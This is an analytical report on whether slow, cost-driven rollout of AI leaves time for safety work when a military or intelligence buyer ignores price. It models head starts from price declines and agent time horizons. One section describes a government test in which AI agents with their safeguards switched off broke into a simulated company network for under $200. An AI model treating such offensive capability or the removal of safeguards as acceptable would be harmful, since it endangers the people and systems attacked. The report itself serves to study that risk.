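# Slow commercial rollout of AI as a safety margin when one buyer ignores cost

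## Why slow rollout is thought to leave time for safety

New technologies usually spread through organisations gradually after they become available, a process called diffusion. For electricity and computers, it took decades. Several writers on artificial intelligence expect advanced AI to diffuse slowly too, because it will be expensive to run or hard to adopt. They welcome the delay because faults can come to light while few people depend on the system, which gives engineers and regulators time to deal with them before many people do.

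The safety margin of an AI capability is the time between its first serious use and its wide use, when people can find and fix its faults. A use is serious if somebody relies on the result for something that matters, which excludes demonstrations and laboratory tests. How useful the margin is depends on who buys first. Most people who reason about slow rollout have in mind a buyer such as a hospital or an insurer, which considers whether the system is worth its price and what happens if it goes wrong. A military or an intelligence agency may ignore cost, meaning that its decision to deploy would not change if the price were many times higher. Such a buyer's head start is how much earlier it deploys a capability than ordinary commercial buyers do.

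In a hypothetical timeline, a company finishes a system in January 2028. An air force starts using it in March 2028, ordinary firms begin to find it affordable in March 2030, and by 2032 it is everywhere. The safety margin, measured as the time between first serious use and wide use, is longer than it would have been without the air force, because serious use began earlier and wide use did not. But for the two years before firms could afford the system, when researchers might have studied it while it was little used, it is instead used against people in military operations. The faults the air force finds will help everyone else only if it discloses them. Within the air force, going from first use to wide use might take only weeks.

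### The argument from price

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the University of Oxford, made this argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). A developer can spend computing power on training a model or on running it. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. For years developers got most of their gains from larger training runs, a cost they paid once and spread over all their users. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, also improve when they work for longer on each question, and that cost comes back with every use. Ord's argument then runs roughly as follows:

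1. Further gains in capability will come largely from inference compute at the time of use.
2. Each tenfold increase in inference compute can raise the cost of using a system by up to ten times.
3. The first systems that do a given job as well as a person may therefore cost more than the person's wages.
4. Few buyers will pay more than the wage for the same work.
5. So there may be a period in which such systems exist, and policymakers and safety researchers can examine them, before they transform society.

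The fourth step is implicit in Ord's report, and he came closer to stating it in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A system that did human-level work for ten cents an hour would have massive effects, he said, while one that cost $10,000 an hour might change little at first. Each fall in price would bring new groups of users, so how fast AI entered society would depend on how fast the price fell, and the release date would matter less. He suggested that one good use of the expensive period would be a six-hour demonstration before the United Nations General Assembly, at a million dollars an hour.

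The supply of chips limits rollout, as money does. If a system needs a hundred times as much inference compute as an equally capable one that got its ability from training, the same data centres can run only a hundredth as many copies. That limits how much work anyone can hand over to the system at once, but it does much less to stop a buyer who wants a few copies for a few important jobs.

Ord's first premise may not hold, because developers might use the extra inference compute during training rather than deployment. They would run a model at great expense, train a successor to produce the same answers cheaply, and repeat. In October 2025, Ord was unsure whether this would work for language models. If it does, a very capable system could be cheap on the day it appears, and outsiders might not have known it was coming. The price argument would then provide no safety margin. Even where the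 argument holds, prices fall whether or not anyone has fixed the system's faults.

### The argument from unreliability

Ord also had a hand in the second argument. He had analysed how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human input, fail as tasks get longer. Margot Stakenborg combined that analysis with the cost of running agents in a forum post called *Agent Economics*. After Ord commented on it, Stakenborg published a longer version in February 2026, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, which adds verification cost, the cost of having people check an agent's work. The longer version supports this argument:

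1. The longer the task, the likelier an agent is to fail at it, and a failed attempt means starting again.
2. Somebody pays for the computing and the checking on every attempt, including the failures.
3. The cost of each success therefore grows faster than the length of the task, while a human worker's cost grows only in proportion to it.
4. Companies will keep agents on short, bounded, checked tasks, where they are cheaper than people.
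5. So long autonomous operation, which is where the worst dangers lie, will stay rare for some years, and safety researchers can use the time.

The mathematics is short. Let *p* be the chance that an agent succeeds at a task, *w* the hourly wage of a person who could do it, *c* the computing cost for each hour of that person's work, and *r* the share of the task's length that a human reviewer spends checking each attempt. On average the agent needs 1/*p* attempts. For a task of *t* hours it costs *t*(*c* + *rw*)/*p* per success, against *tw* for the person. The agent is cheaper only when

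*p* > *c*/*w* + *r*.

Even if computing were free, so that *c* was zero, the agent would still have to succeed more often than *r* to be worth using. If careful checking takes a fifth as long as the task, an agent that succeeds less than one time in five takes up more of the reviewer's time than it saves. Since *p* falls as tasks lengthen, there is always some length beyond which hiring a person is cheaper.

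How fast *p* falls is less certain. Ord had suggested a constant chance of failure per hour, so that an agent with even odds on a one-hour task would have a one-in-four chance on a two-hour task. In a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord thinks is probably right, the failure rate declines as the agent gets further into the task. That makes success on long tasks more likely than under a constant rate, but on Stakenborg's figures their cost still grows faster than their length. Stakenborg expects the barrier to last into 2028 and possibly 2029. The estimate depends on agents' time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed half the time, continuing to double every seven months from about five hours in early 2026. It also depends on agents remaining unable to learn from a task while they are doing it, and Stakenborg says the margin collapses if someone solves that problem.

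When another attempt costs almost nothing, paying a person to watch an agent may cost more than letting it fail and retry. Stakenborg therefore expects very cheap inference to produce many lightly supervised agents on short tasks. Falling prices would then do little to make long autonomous projects feasible, and would weaken the checking that short tasks depend on for safety.

### The argument from diffusion

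In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of technology to distinguish invention of a method, innovation that turns it into a product, and adoption by particular people and firms. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it can require new workplaces, laws and habits. Factory owners had electric power for decades before they got much out of it, because they first had to redesign their factories.

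Their argument for high-stakes work comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes the world when organisations deploy it. A better method in a laboratory has no such effect by itself.
2. Where errors are costly, testing cannot anticipate all the conditions of real use, so organisations have to extend a system's use in small steps.
3. Regulators, courts and customers penalise those who go faster.
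4. So adoption in high-stakes work will trail capability by years or decades, and people and institutions will have time to adapt.

The second premise has the best evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty applications in which software predicts what people will do in order to make decisions about them, including predictions of criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic, which seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. For the third premise, they cite self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

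This version has an advantage over the price argument because adoption slows in response to faults. A hospital that catches a bad sepsis tool stops using it, and the next hospital hears about it. This kind of delay tends to last as long as the problem does. The forecasts are less certain. Some of the usage data dates from August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also objects that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make the essay's supposed limits irrelevant. If that is right, the margin shrinks for every buyer, regardless of budget.

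### The shared premise, and what the authors concede

All three arguments depend on the first possible user having a reason to wait. In Ord's, the reason is that hardly anyone will pay $10,000 an hour for work that a person does for $50. In Stakenborg's, it is the cost of failed attempts and of the people who check them. In Narayanan and Kapoor's, it is the prospect of regulatory action, lawsuits and lost customers. These are assumptions about buyers, and nothing in the technology guarantees that cost or liability will hold back whoever could deploy first. Ord, Stakenborg, and Narayanan and Kapoor all point to users who may not be held back.

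When his interviewer at 80,000 Hours asked about rich and powerful people getting superhuman advice years before everyone else, Ord replied that this could happen on the open market, but that his concern "would be greatest about the company itself". A developer might use a million times the usual inference compute on work it considered important, or its home government might want the same. He thought such use "outside the open market" was perhaps the most worrying. It would also be hard to detect, because one job at a million times the normal level uses only as much compute as a million ordinary users, which can be small compared with what the developer used for training.

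Stakenborg considers a state that runs fifty agents at once on week-long pieces of a larger plan, keeps the successful attempts and has human strategists combine the results. This would cost at most about $26 million a year, one of several sums Stakenborg calls "rounding errors in a state intelligence budget". People able to coordinate the work would still be scarce. A rich state's agent is also no more likely than anyone else's to finish a month-long plan on any single attempt, although the state can afford many more attempts.

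Narayanan and Kapoor concede, "We explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis", citing its classified capabilities and unique dynamics. In May 2026, they added in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They had criminals and other misusers in mind, and their remedy is resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand and recover from attacks. But the remark also seems to apply to some government users, since a small intelligence unit that builds and runs its own tools has more in common with that attacker than with a hospital.

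These concessions weaken the three arguments to different degrees. The price argument does not apply to a buyer who ignores cost. The reliability argument still partly applies, because such a buyer can pay for retries but still needs competent reviewers and cannot buy a better success rate. Indifference to price does not by itself weaken the diffusion argument, since an organisation with unlimited money still has good reason to go slowly if it answers to courts, regulators and customers. To refute that argument, someone would have to show that the buyer also escapes the consequences of its mistakes.

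### Sullivan's reply

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that AI is spreading through the armed forces differently from how it spreads through business. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its model Claude. Less than a day later, the US military reportedly used Claude as it began operations in Iran. Sullivan takes these events as a sign of the difference, and he offers three reasons for it.

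Militaries have more incentive than companies to adopt AI early. A profitable firm has little reason to disturb what works, and uncertainty about what AI can do makes it hesitate. A commander has to assume that the enemy is looking for the same advantage and prepare for the worst case, so the same uncertainty is a reason to hurry. Procurement rules also allow faster adoption through fast-track and classified routes for urgent needs, and the Pentagon describes moving too slowly as the greater risk in its AI strategy.

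Taxpayers pay for weapons projects that fail. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing suppliers, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Mistakes may harm civilians in a war zone far more than taxpayers. Sullivan's main example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where the number of targets the army identified rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law of armed conflict allows some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive for the strike, and lawyers judge each strike separately. With many more targets, total civilian deaths can rise steeply even if every target is lawful and every strike passes the test.

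Military secrecy removes the last check, which is that other people find out about failures. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, applicants sue. In war, even the people who struck a target often can't learn the truth about it. Classification keeps the data from outside researchers, and legal doctrines such as the state secrets privilege can keep a failure out of court. Secrecy affects the safety margin more directly than speed does, because an early military user might run into a serious fault without anyone else learning of it.

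Sullivan is persuasive about who bears the costs and about secrecy, but he gives less evidence about head starts. The four companies with Pentagon contracts were already selling their models to the public, so the purchases show that the Pentagon will spend freely on products others can also buy, but not that it gets capabilities years before the market. The evidence on speed is also limited. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), the Pentagon launched its internal platform for generative AI 54 days after the order to build it, and the platform reached 1.7 million active users within about six months. That is very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point about civilian use applies here too, since the number of users does not show how much work they hand over or how much depends on it.

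The two Princeton authors' May 2026 essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, deals with misuse and does not take up the challenge. The nearest thing to a rebuttal is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), by a former Army aviation officer. Steckler finds the obstacles to adoption "significant and wide-ranging" in peacetime and even in a limited war. He lists eight kinds, including cultural inertia, slow bureaucracy, weak industrial capacity, and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing forces. He points out that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. He thinks a total war with an equal adversary would lower most of these barriers, but not all.

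Steckler and Sullivan disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Steckler studies autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest applications, and he accepts that software is easier to build and spread. Much of Sullivan's evidence concerns software that helps people choose targets or handle documents. A military could adopt that kind of software quickly and still be slow to adopt autonomous drones. Steckler's barriers have little to do with price or lawsuits, so they would slow even a buyer who cared about neither. There may therefore be a safety margin that none of the three original arguments describes.

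### What an assessor has to settle

Someone judging how much time slow rollout leaves for a particular capability can answer the following questions in order, since the early answers can narrow the later questions or make them unnecessary.

1. Can money bring the capability forward at all, and by how many months? If the obstacle is that agents fail at long tasks, a larger budget mostly pays for more attempts.
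2. Would the armed force in question really pay whatever it took, and what slows it down when price does not? Security approval, testing or a shortage of trained people could use up the whole head start.
3. Who else might be early? Intelligence agencies, other countries' forces and the AI companies themselves face different obstacles, and the quickest of them sets the date of first serious use.
4. Does the resulting estimate fit what happened when militaries bought earlier technologies ahead of the market?
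5. Where would the first faults cause harm, and who would learn of them? Time is of little use to people who never hear what went wrong.
6. Which civilian laws reach that use, and where they stop, which military or intelligence overseers have the access and the authority to step in?
7. Which safeguards would still work if the buyer did not care what the system cost?

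## Estimating how much sooner a buyer can deploy by paying more

When price is the only thing keeping ordinary firms from using an AI capability, a buyer willing to pay more can start earlier. How much earlier depends mainly on how fast the price falls.

### From price to years

Take one fixed job, such as checking a contract as well as a competent lawyer would. When a system first becomes able to do it, the job costs *L* dollars. The price of the same job then falls by a factor of *r* each year, so after *t* years it is *L*/*r*^*t*. Ordinary buyers start once the price reaches *W*, which for most work is somewhere near the wage of the person who does it now. Another buyer will pay *K* times that. Ordinary buyers wait ln(*L*/*W*)/ln *r* years, and the other buyer waits only ln(*L*/*KW*)/ln *r*. Subtracting the shorter wait from the longer leaves

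head start = ln *K* / ln *r* years.

A buyer who will pay 100 times the ordinary price therefore gets a head start of 2.9 years if prices fall fivefold a year, 2 years if they fall tenfold, and 1.25 years if they fall fortyfold. The table gives the head start in years for other values.

| | *r* = 1.7 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 10 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| *K* = 100 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
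| *K* = 1,000 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

An assessor needs only a rough estimate of *K*. If prices fall tenfold a year, a tenfold error in *K* changes the estimated lead by one year. Any time the buyer spends on security approval reduces that lead by the same amount.

The formula holds only if the launch price is at least as high as the richer buyer's limit. Suppose a system launches at 20 times what ordinary buyers will pay. A buyer willing to pay 100 times as much as they will and one willing to pay a million times as much both start on launch day. Both are ln 20/ln *r* years ahead, or 1.3 years if prices fall tenfold a year. For a buyer who ignores cost, the launch premium *L*/*W* therefore replaces *K*. Launch prices are also easier to find out than an air force's willingness to pay. Ord contrasts $10,000 for an hour of AI work with $50 for an hour of a person's, a premium of 200. That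 gives a head start of 2.3 years if prices fall tenfold a year, or 3.3 if they fall fivefold. If the launch price is below *W*, everybody can afford the system at once, and price gives the richer buyer no head start.

### How fast prices fall

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In its example, an AI that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 at first, $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A ministry with $50,000 to spend could therefore deploy it two years before a firm that would pay only $500.

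Epoch AI also reports a measured case from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for, to score about 27%. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

The fortyfold rate comes from older work by Epoch AI on the price per token of models that could match a given score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Across the scores Epoch AI followed, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Epoch AI now considers those figures less than ideal evidence because they leave out reasoning models, which can use so many tokens that an answer is expensive even when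 each token is cheap. Models may also have done better on the tests than their general ability would suggest.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, handled the token problem by pricing whole tests. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time. They took these prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a cost-conscious buyer would choose from those. The last column below applies the head-start formula to their results.

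| Test | Yearly fall in price (90% interval) | Head start at *K* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 2.8 years (1.9 to 5.1) |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 1.9 years (1.4 to 2.8) |
| Software repair | 4.7× (0.7 to 32) | 3.0 years (1.3 to no upper limit) |

Software repair is the closest of the three to the work agents do, but the software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough that prices may not have fallen at all.

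Prices also fell at very different speeds depending on how good the model had to be. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. At *K* = 100, a buyer could therefore deploy 1.3 years sooner at the fast rate and almost nine years sooner at the slow one. Estimates for a new capability should give more weight to the fast rate, since new capabilities start out at the top of the range. In the mathematics data, a model that cost ten cents to test matched the score a one-dollar model had reached about three months before, so paying ten times as much made that score available about three months sooner.

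There are reasons to expect the price of real work to fall more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and a smaller part to better hardware, and they think competition between suppliers accounts for some of the rest. Competition would not lower the price of a capability that only one company can supply. Epoch AI says that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in general use, so test prices may fall faster than the price of dependable work. A range of five to ten for *r* seems reasonable for planning, and 40 can be used to check how short the head start could be.

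### What more attempts buy

All of this assumes that the system can do the job and merely costs too much. When an agent usually fails at the job, a rich buyer can pay for more attempts, and how much that helps depends on how the chance of success falls with the length of the task. Stakenborg uses a formula that Hamilton fitted to measurements of AI agents:

*P* = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*), where *λ* = *T*50/(ln 2)^(1/*κ*).

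*P* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *t* is the length of the task in hours of human work. *T*50 is the agent's time horizon. The exponent *κ* (kappa) describes how the risk of failure changes along the way. A value of 1 gives Ord's constant hourly risk, and lower values give Hamilton's declining one. Hamilton's estimates are between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The scale *λ* (lambda) is there to make *P* exactly one half when *t* equals *T*50. Substituting it gives a form that is easier to use:

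*P* = 2^(−(*t*/*T*50)^*κ*).

Neither version has a term for money. Stakenborg assumed a horizon of 5 hours and *κ* = 0.7 for early 2026, which gives a 40-hour task a 5.1% chance of success. If attempts are independent, 20 of them have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and 57 have a 95% chance. At Stakenborg's prices an attempt costs $704 in computing, so 20 attempts cost about $14,000. A buyer who ignores cost would pay that, even though a person could do the work once for $6,000.

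But somebody has to recognise which attempt succeeded. If a reviewer spends a fifth of the task's length on each one, checking 20 attempts takes 160 hours, or four weeks of an expert's time for a 65% chance of getting one week's work. The reviewer also has to be very accurate. If the reviewer accepts every good attempt and wrongly accepts one bad attempt in ten, nearly two thirds of the accepted attempts will be bad, because only about 5% of all attempts are good. Making more attempts doesn't reduce that share, because the same proportion of them will be bad.

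A large budget helps most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass tests or breaking into a network. Militaries and intelligence agencies want some of these tasks done. A large budget helps much less with judging whether an intelligence assessment is sound.

Attempts aren't independent either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, produces most measurements of time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, ten attempts would almost guarantee success on each task, but by METR's figures about a third of the tasks would remain undone. The 65% chance of completing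 the week-long task in 20 attempts is therefore the best case. If the same few tasks succeed every time and the others never do, 20 attempts do no better than one, and the chance stays at 5%.

### Fifty agents at once

Stakenborg's state with fifty agents avoids some of this by giving each agent a week-long piece of a larger plan. On average, fifty attempts produce 2.6 successes with a 5-hour horizon and 25 with a 40-hour horizon.

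The success counts follow from the formula, but the yearly costs beside them cover far more than one batch of attempts. For the 40-hour horizon, Stakenborg gives $17.3 million a year, which is the cost of running fifty agents day and night for 360 days at 80 steps an hour and 50 cents a step. Each agent makes 216 40-hour attempts in that time, so the money buys 10,800 attempts and about 5,400 successes. A single batch of fifty attempts costs $80,000.

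The yearly figure also leaves out checking. If checking each attempt takes a fifth as long as the task, reviewers would need 86,400 hours, or about 43 people working full time. At Stakenborg's wage of $150 an hour, this adds $13 million, which is still little for a state. Finding 43 people for a secret project who can tell good work from bad is harder than paying them, and the project would need others to fit 5,400 results into a plan. Recomputing the costs therefore strengthens Stakenborg's claim that such a state would run short of skilled people before money.

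Some of Stakenborg's other figures contradict each other. One passage gives a 50% chance of completing a week-long task at a 20-hour horizon, but the formula and Stakenborg's own table give 32%. Stakenborg also gives the chance of completing a month-long plan at a 40-hour horizon as both 12.5% and 16.1%, and the formula supports the higher number.

A more important inconsistency is in Stakenborg's claim that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than having one agent retry the whole plan. The example cuts a 160-hour plan into ten 16-hour pieces, again with a 40-hour horizon. Each piece has a 69% chance of success, so all ten succeed together only 2.6% of the time, against 16% for a single agent attempting the whole plan. But this comparison assumes that the single agent can retry and that failed pieces can't be rerun. If a reviewer checks each piece and reruns the failures,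 the ten pieces take about 230 hours of agent work on average, while retrying the whole plan until it succeeds takes about 1,000. Elsewhere Stakenborg recommends dividing tasks for this reason. Splitting is therefore better only if competent reviewers are available.

### Horizons have grown faster than the forecast

Stakenborg forecast that agents' time horizon would reach 10 hours in September 2026 and 40 hours in November 2027. The forecast assumed a doubling time of seven months, which was reasonable at the time because METR (2026) had found a doubling time of 196 days in its data going back to 2019.

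Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The 40-hour horizon thus arrived a year earlier than Stakenborg forecast. If the pace holds and *κ* stays at 0.7, agents will have an even chance of finishing a month-long task by about mid-2027, rather than in January 2029 as Stakenborg expected.

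Faster progress also shortens the head start that extra attempts give. Under the formula, a buyer who can make 20 independent attempts and always spot a success has an even chance of completing a task about 9.6 times as long as the agent's horizon. Other buyers have to wait for the horizon to grow by that factor, which takes a little over three doublings. That wait was about 23 months when the horizon doubled every seven months, and it is about 12 months now that the doubling time is 3.6 months. The head start would be shorter still if attempts tended to fail in the same way or the reviewer made mistakes.

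The pace of growth is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would put GPT-6 Astra's horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours and its chance of success on a week-long task between 29% and 68%.

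The horizon levels are uncertain for other reasons too. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Its earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The new set includes much longer tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more steadily, so the recent gains came after the unusually easy stretch.

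A computer can score most of the measured tasks, and agents do worse on tasks where a person has to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this second kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. So a buyer short of reviewers who had another AI check work that depends on judgment would, at present, get a worse review than a person would give.

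Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. Those two are the best models on public sale, so a buyer could not reach that standard simply by paying for a better model.

### Whether agents are getting dearer relative to people

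The launch premium limits the head start, so it matters whether new agents cost more or less than the people who could do the same work. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines this question, starting from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its budget per task. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost, which can be compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

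Each model has what Ord calls a sweet spot, where its hourly cost is lowest. That lowest cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond that point, extra spending brings diminishing returns. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate, and still failed half the time. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further and further behind the horizons METR reports. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older model, o1, so their true costs might be several times lower.

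A later reanalysis of METR's records of individual attempts reached the opposite conclusion. When frontier models succeeded at tasks close to their horizon, the computing typically cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this ratio did not rise from one generation to the next. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed progress, and the horizon under that cap still doubled about every three months.

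The two methods disagree because Ord calculates hourly cost by dividing a spending limit by a task length that does not match it. A model reaches its full horizon in METR's chart only if the limit is high enough to pay for some successes on tasks much longer than that horizon. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 per success on tasks of one to two hours, but Ord's method uses a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. According to the reanalysis, his method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

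The reanalysis is also biased, because it counts mainly successes and agents may succeed more often on cheaper tasks. Including failures raised the ratio noticeably for o1 and o3, but the reanalysis still found no upward trend. Its evidence on the cost of successful attempts is better than Ord's because it uses bills for actual attempts and covers more models. Gundlach and colleagues, however, find that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a given test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, and they warn that access could become concentrated among users with large budgets. Their figures are for record scores on fixed tests, where a small improvement can require much more computing.

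The outcome of this dispute changes the estimated head start by less than a year. If frontier agents launch at 3% of the human cost, there is no launch premium, and paying more gives no buyer a head start. In Ord's most expensive case, an agent costs $350 against $120 for a human, a premium of about three. By the formula, that gives a head start of six months if prices fall tenfold a year and eight months if they fall fivefold.

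Ord's curves also show how little a very large budget adds to a single attempt. He marks the point at which a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Even if returns got no worse beyond that point, spending 100 times as much would lengthen the horizon by less than 60%. At the current pace of progress, ordinary buyers would reach that longer horizon in about two and a half months.

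### Where access decides who goes first

Cyberattack is one field in which price already no longer affects how soon a buyer can deploy AI. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test in which AI agents tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that experts had reviewed the network's security design and that no way in had been deliberately planted. Experts had spent five months building the network, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026), and AISI expected it to withstand attack for some time.

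*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 of its runs. AISI's blog post on the test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, gives a median cost of $168, which is less than the cost of an hour and a half of work by Ord's software engineer. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended.

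At that price a criminal gang can afford what an intelligence agency can, and the head-start formula gives zero for any *K*. It is also unclear whether a bigger budget would have provided the capability sooner, because the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on every attempt.

Ordinary customers lack access to the models without safeguards. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, and warns that the results do not reflect what the models do with safeguards on, as they are for the public. The first buyer to deploy is therefore one that the developer allows to use the model without safeguards, or that gets such access some other way. Its head start lasts until others have an equally capable model without working safeguards.

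That could happen through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these models are a few months to a year behind the frontier in general performance. If the lag is the same for hacking, an agency with privileged access would be that far ahead, whatever its budget. The developer can lengthen that lead by withholding access from others or end it by releasing the model without safeguards, and it can do either before the price falls.

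## Judging whether the US military ignores cost, and what else slows it

So far this report has assumed that one buyer ignores cost, with the US military as the obvious candidate. Evidence for this would be the military paying far more than other customers for the same product, or buying one that everybody else considers too expensive. High total spending proves little, because an organisation with millions of staff spends a lot even on ordinary supplies. By that standard, the case that the Pentagon would pay any price for AI is weak. There is strong evidence that its leaders want AI quickly, but they have often waited months for products the public already had.

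### What the Pentagon's leaders have ordered

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Its most specific order is for the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the department's shared AI programmes, to arrange for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The strategy makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

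He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, and because his memo is largely about bureaucracy, he could also mean agreement between offices. Either way, he wants officials to accept the risk and go ahead.

Most of the other orders aim to reduce delay inside the department. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. The teams on seven showcase projects, including AI agents for battle management, report progress monthly and had six months to produce a first demonstration with users.

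Hegseth hardly mentions cost. He names two primary criteria for choosing models, the speed of updates and "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. He promises "substantial resources" for computing and points to money from Congress's 2025 budget law and a reserve fund, but gives no sums. This is only weak evidence of indifference to price. Procurement rules set by statute still apply, and Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions, so an expensive system that few people used would probably lose its funding.

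Even if the department always met the 30-day target, it would still get each publicly released model up to a month after everyone else. A buyer expecting a long lead over the market would have asked for models before their release.

### What the department pays

The Pentagon's four AI contracts of 2025 are weak evidence that it ignores price, because they are a small share of its budget. Each is worth up to $200 million, for a total of up to $800 million. If all four run for two years, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did, that is at most $400 million a year. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, describe the department as "a nearly $1 trillion organization", so the contracts could take at most about 0.04% of its money each year.

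Dividing $400 million among the 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, gives about $235 per user a year, or $20 a month, roughly the price of a standard consumer chatbot subscription. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the contracts pay for prototypes, the department may spend less than the ceiling, and it may license the platform's models under other agreements. But nothing in these figures suggests that the department is paying 100 times the commercial rate.

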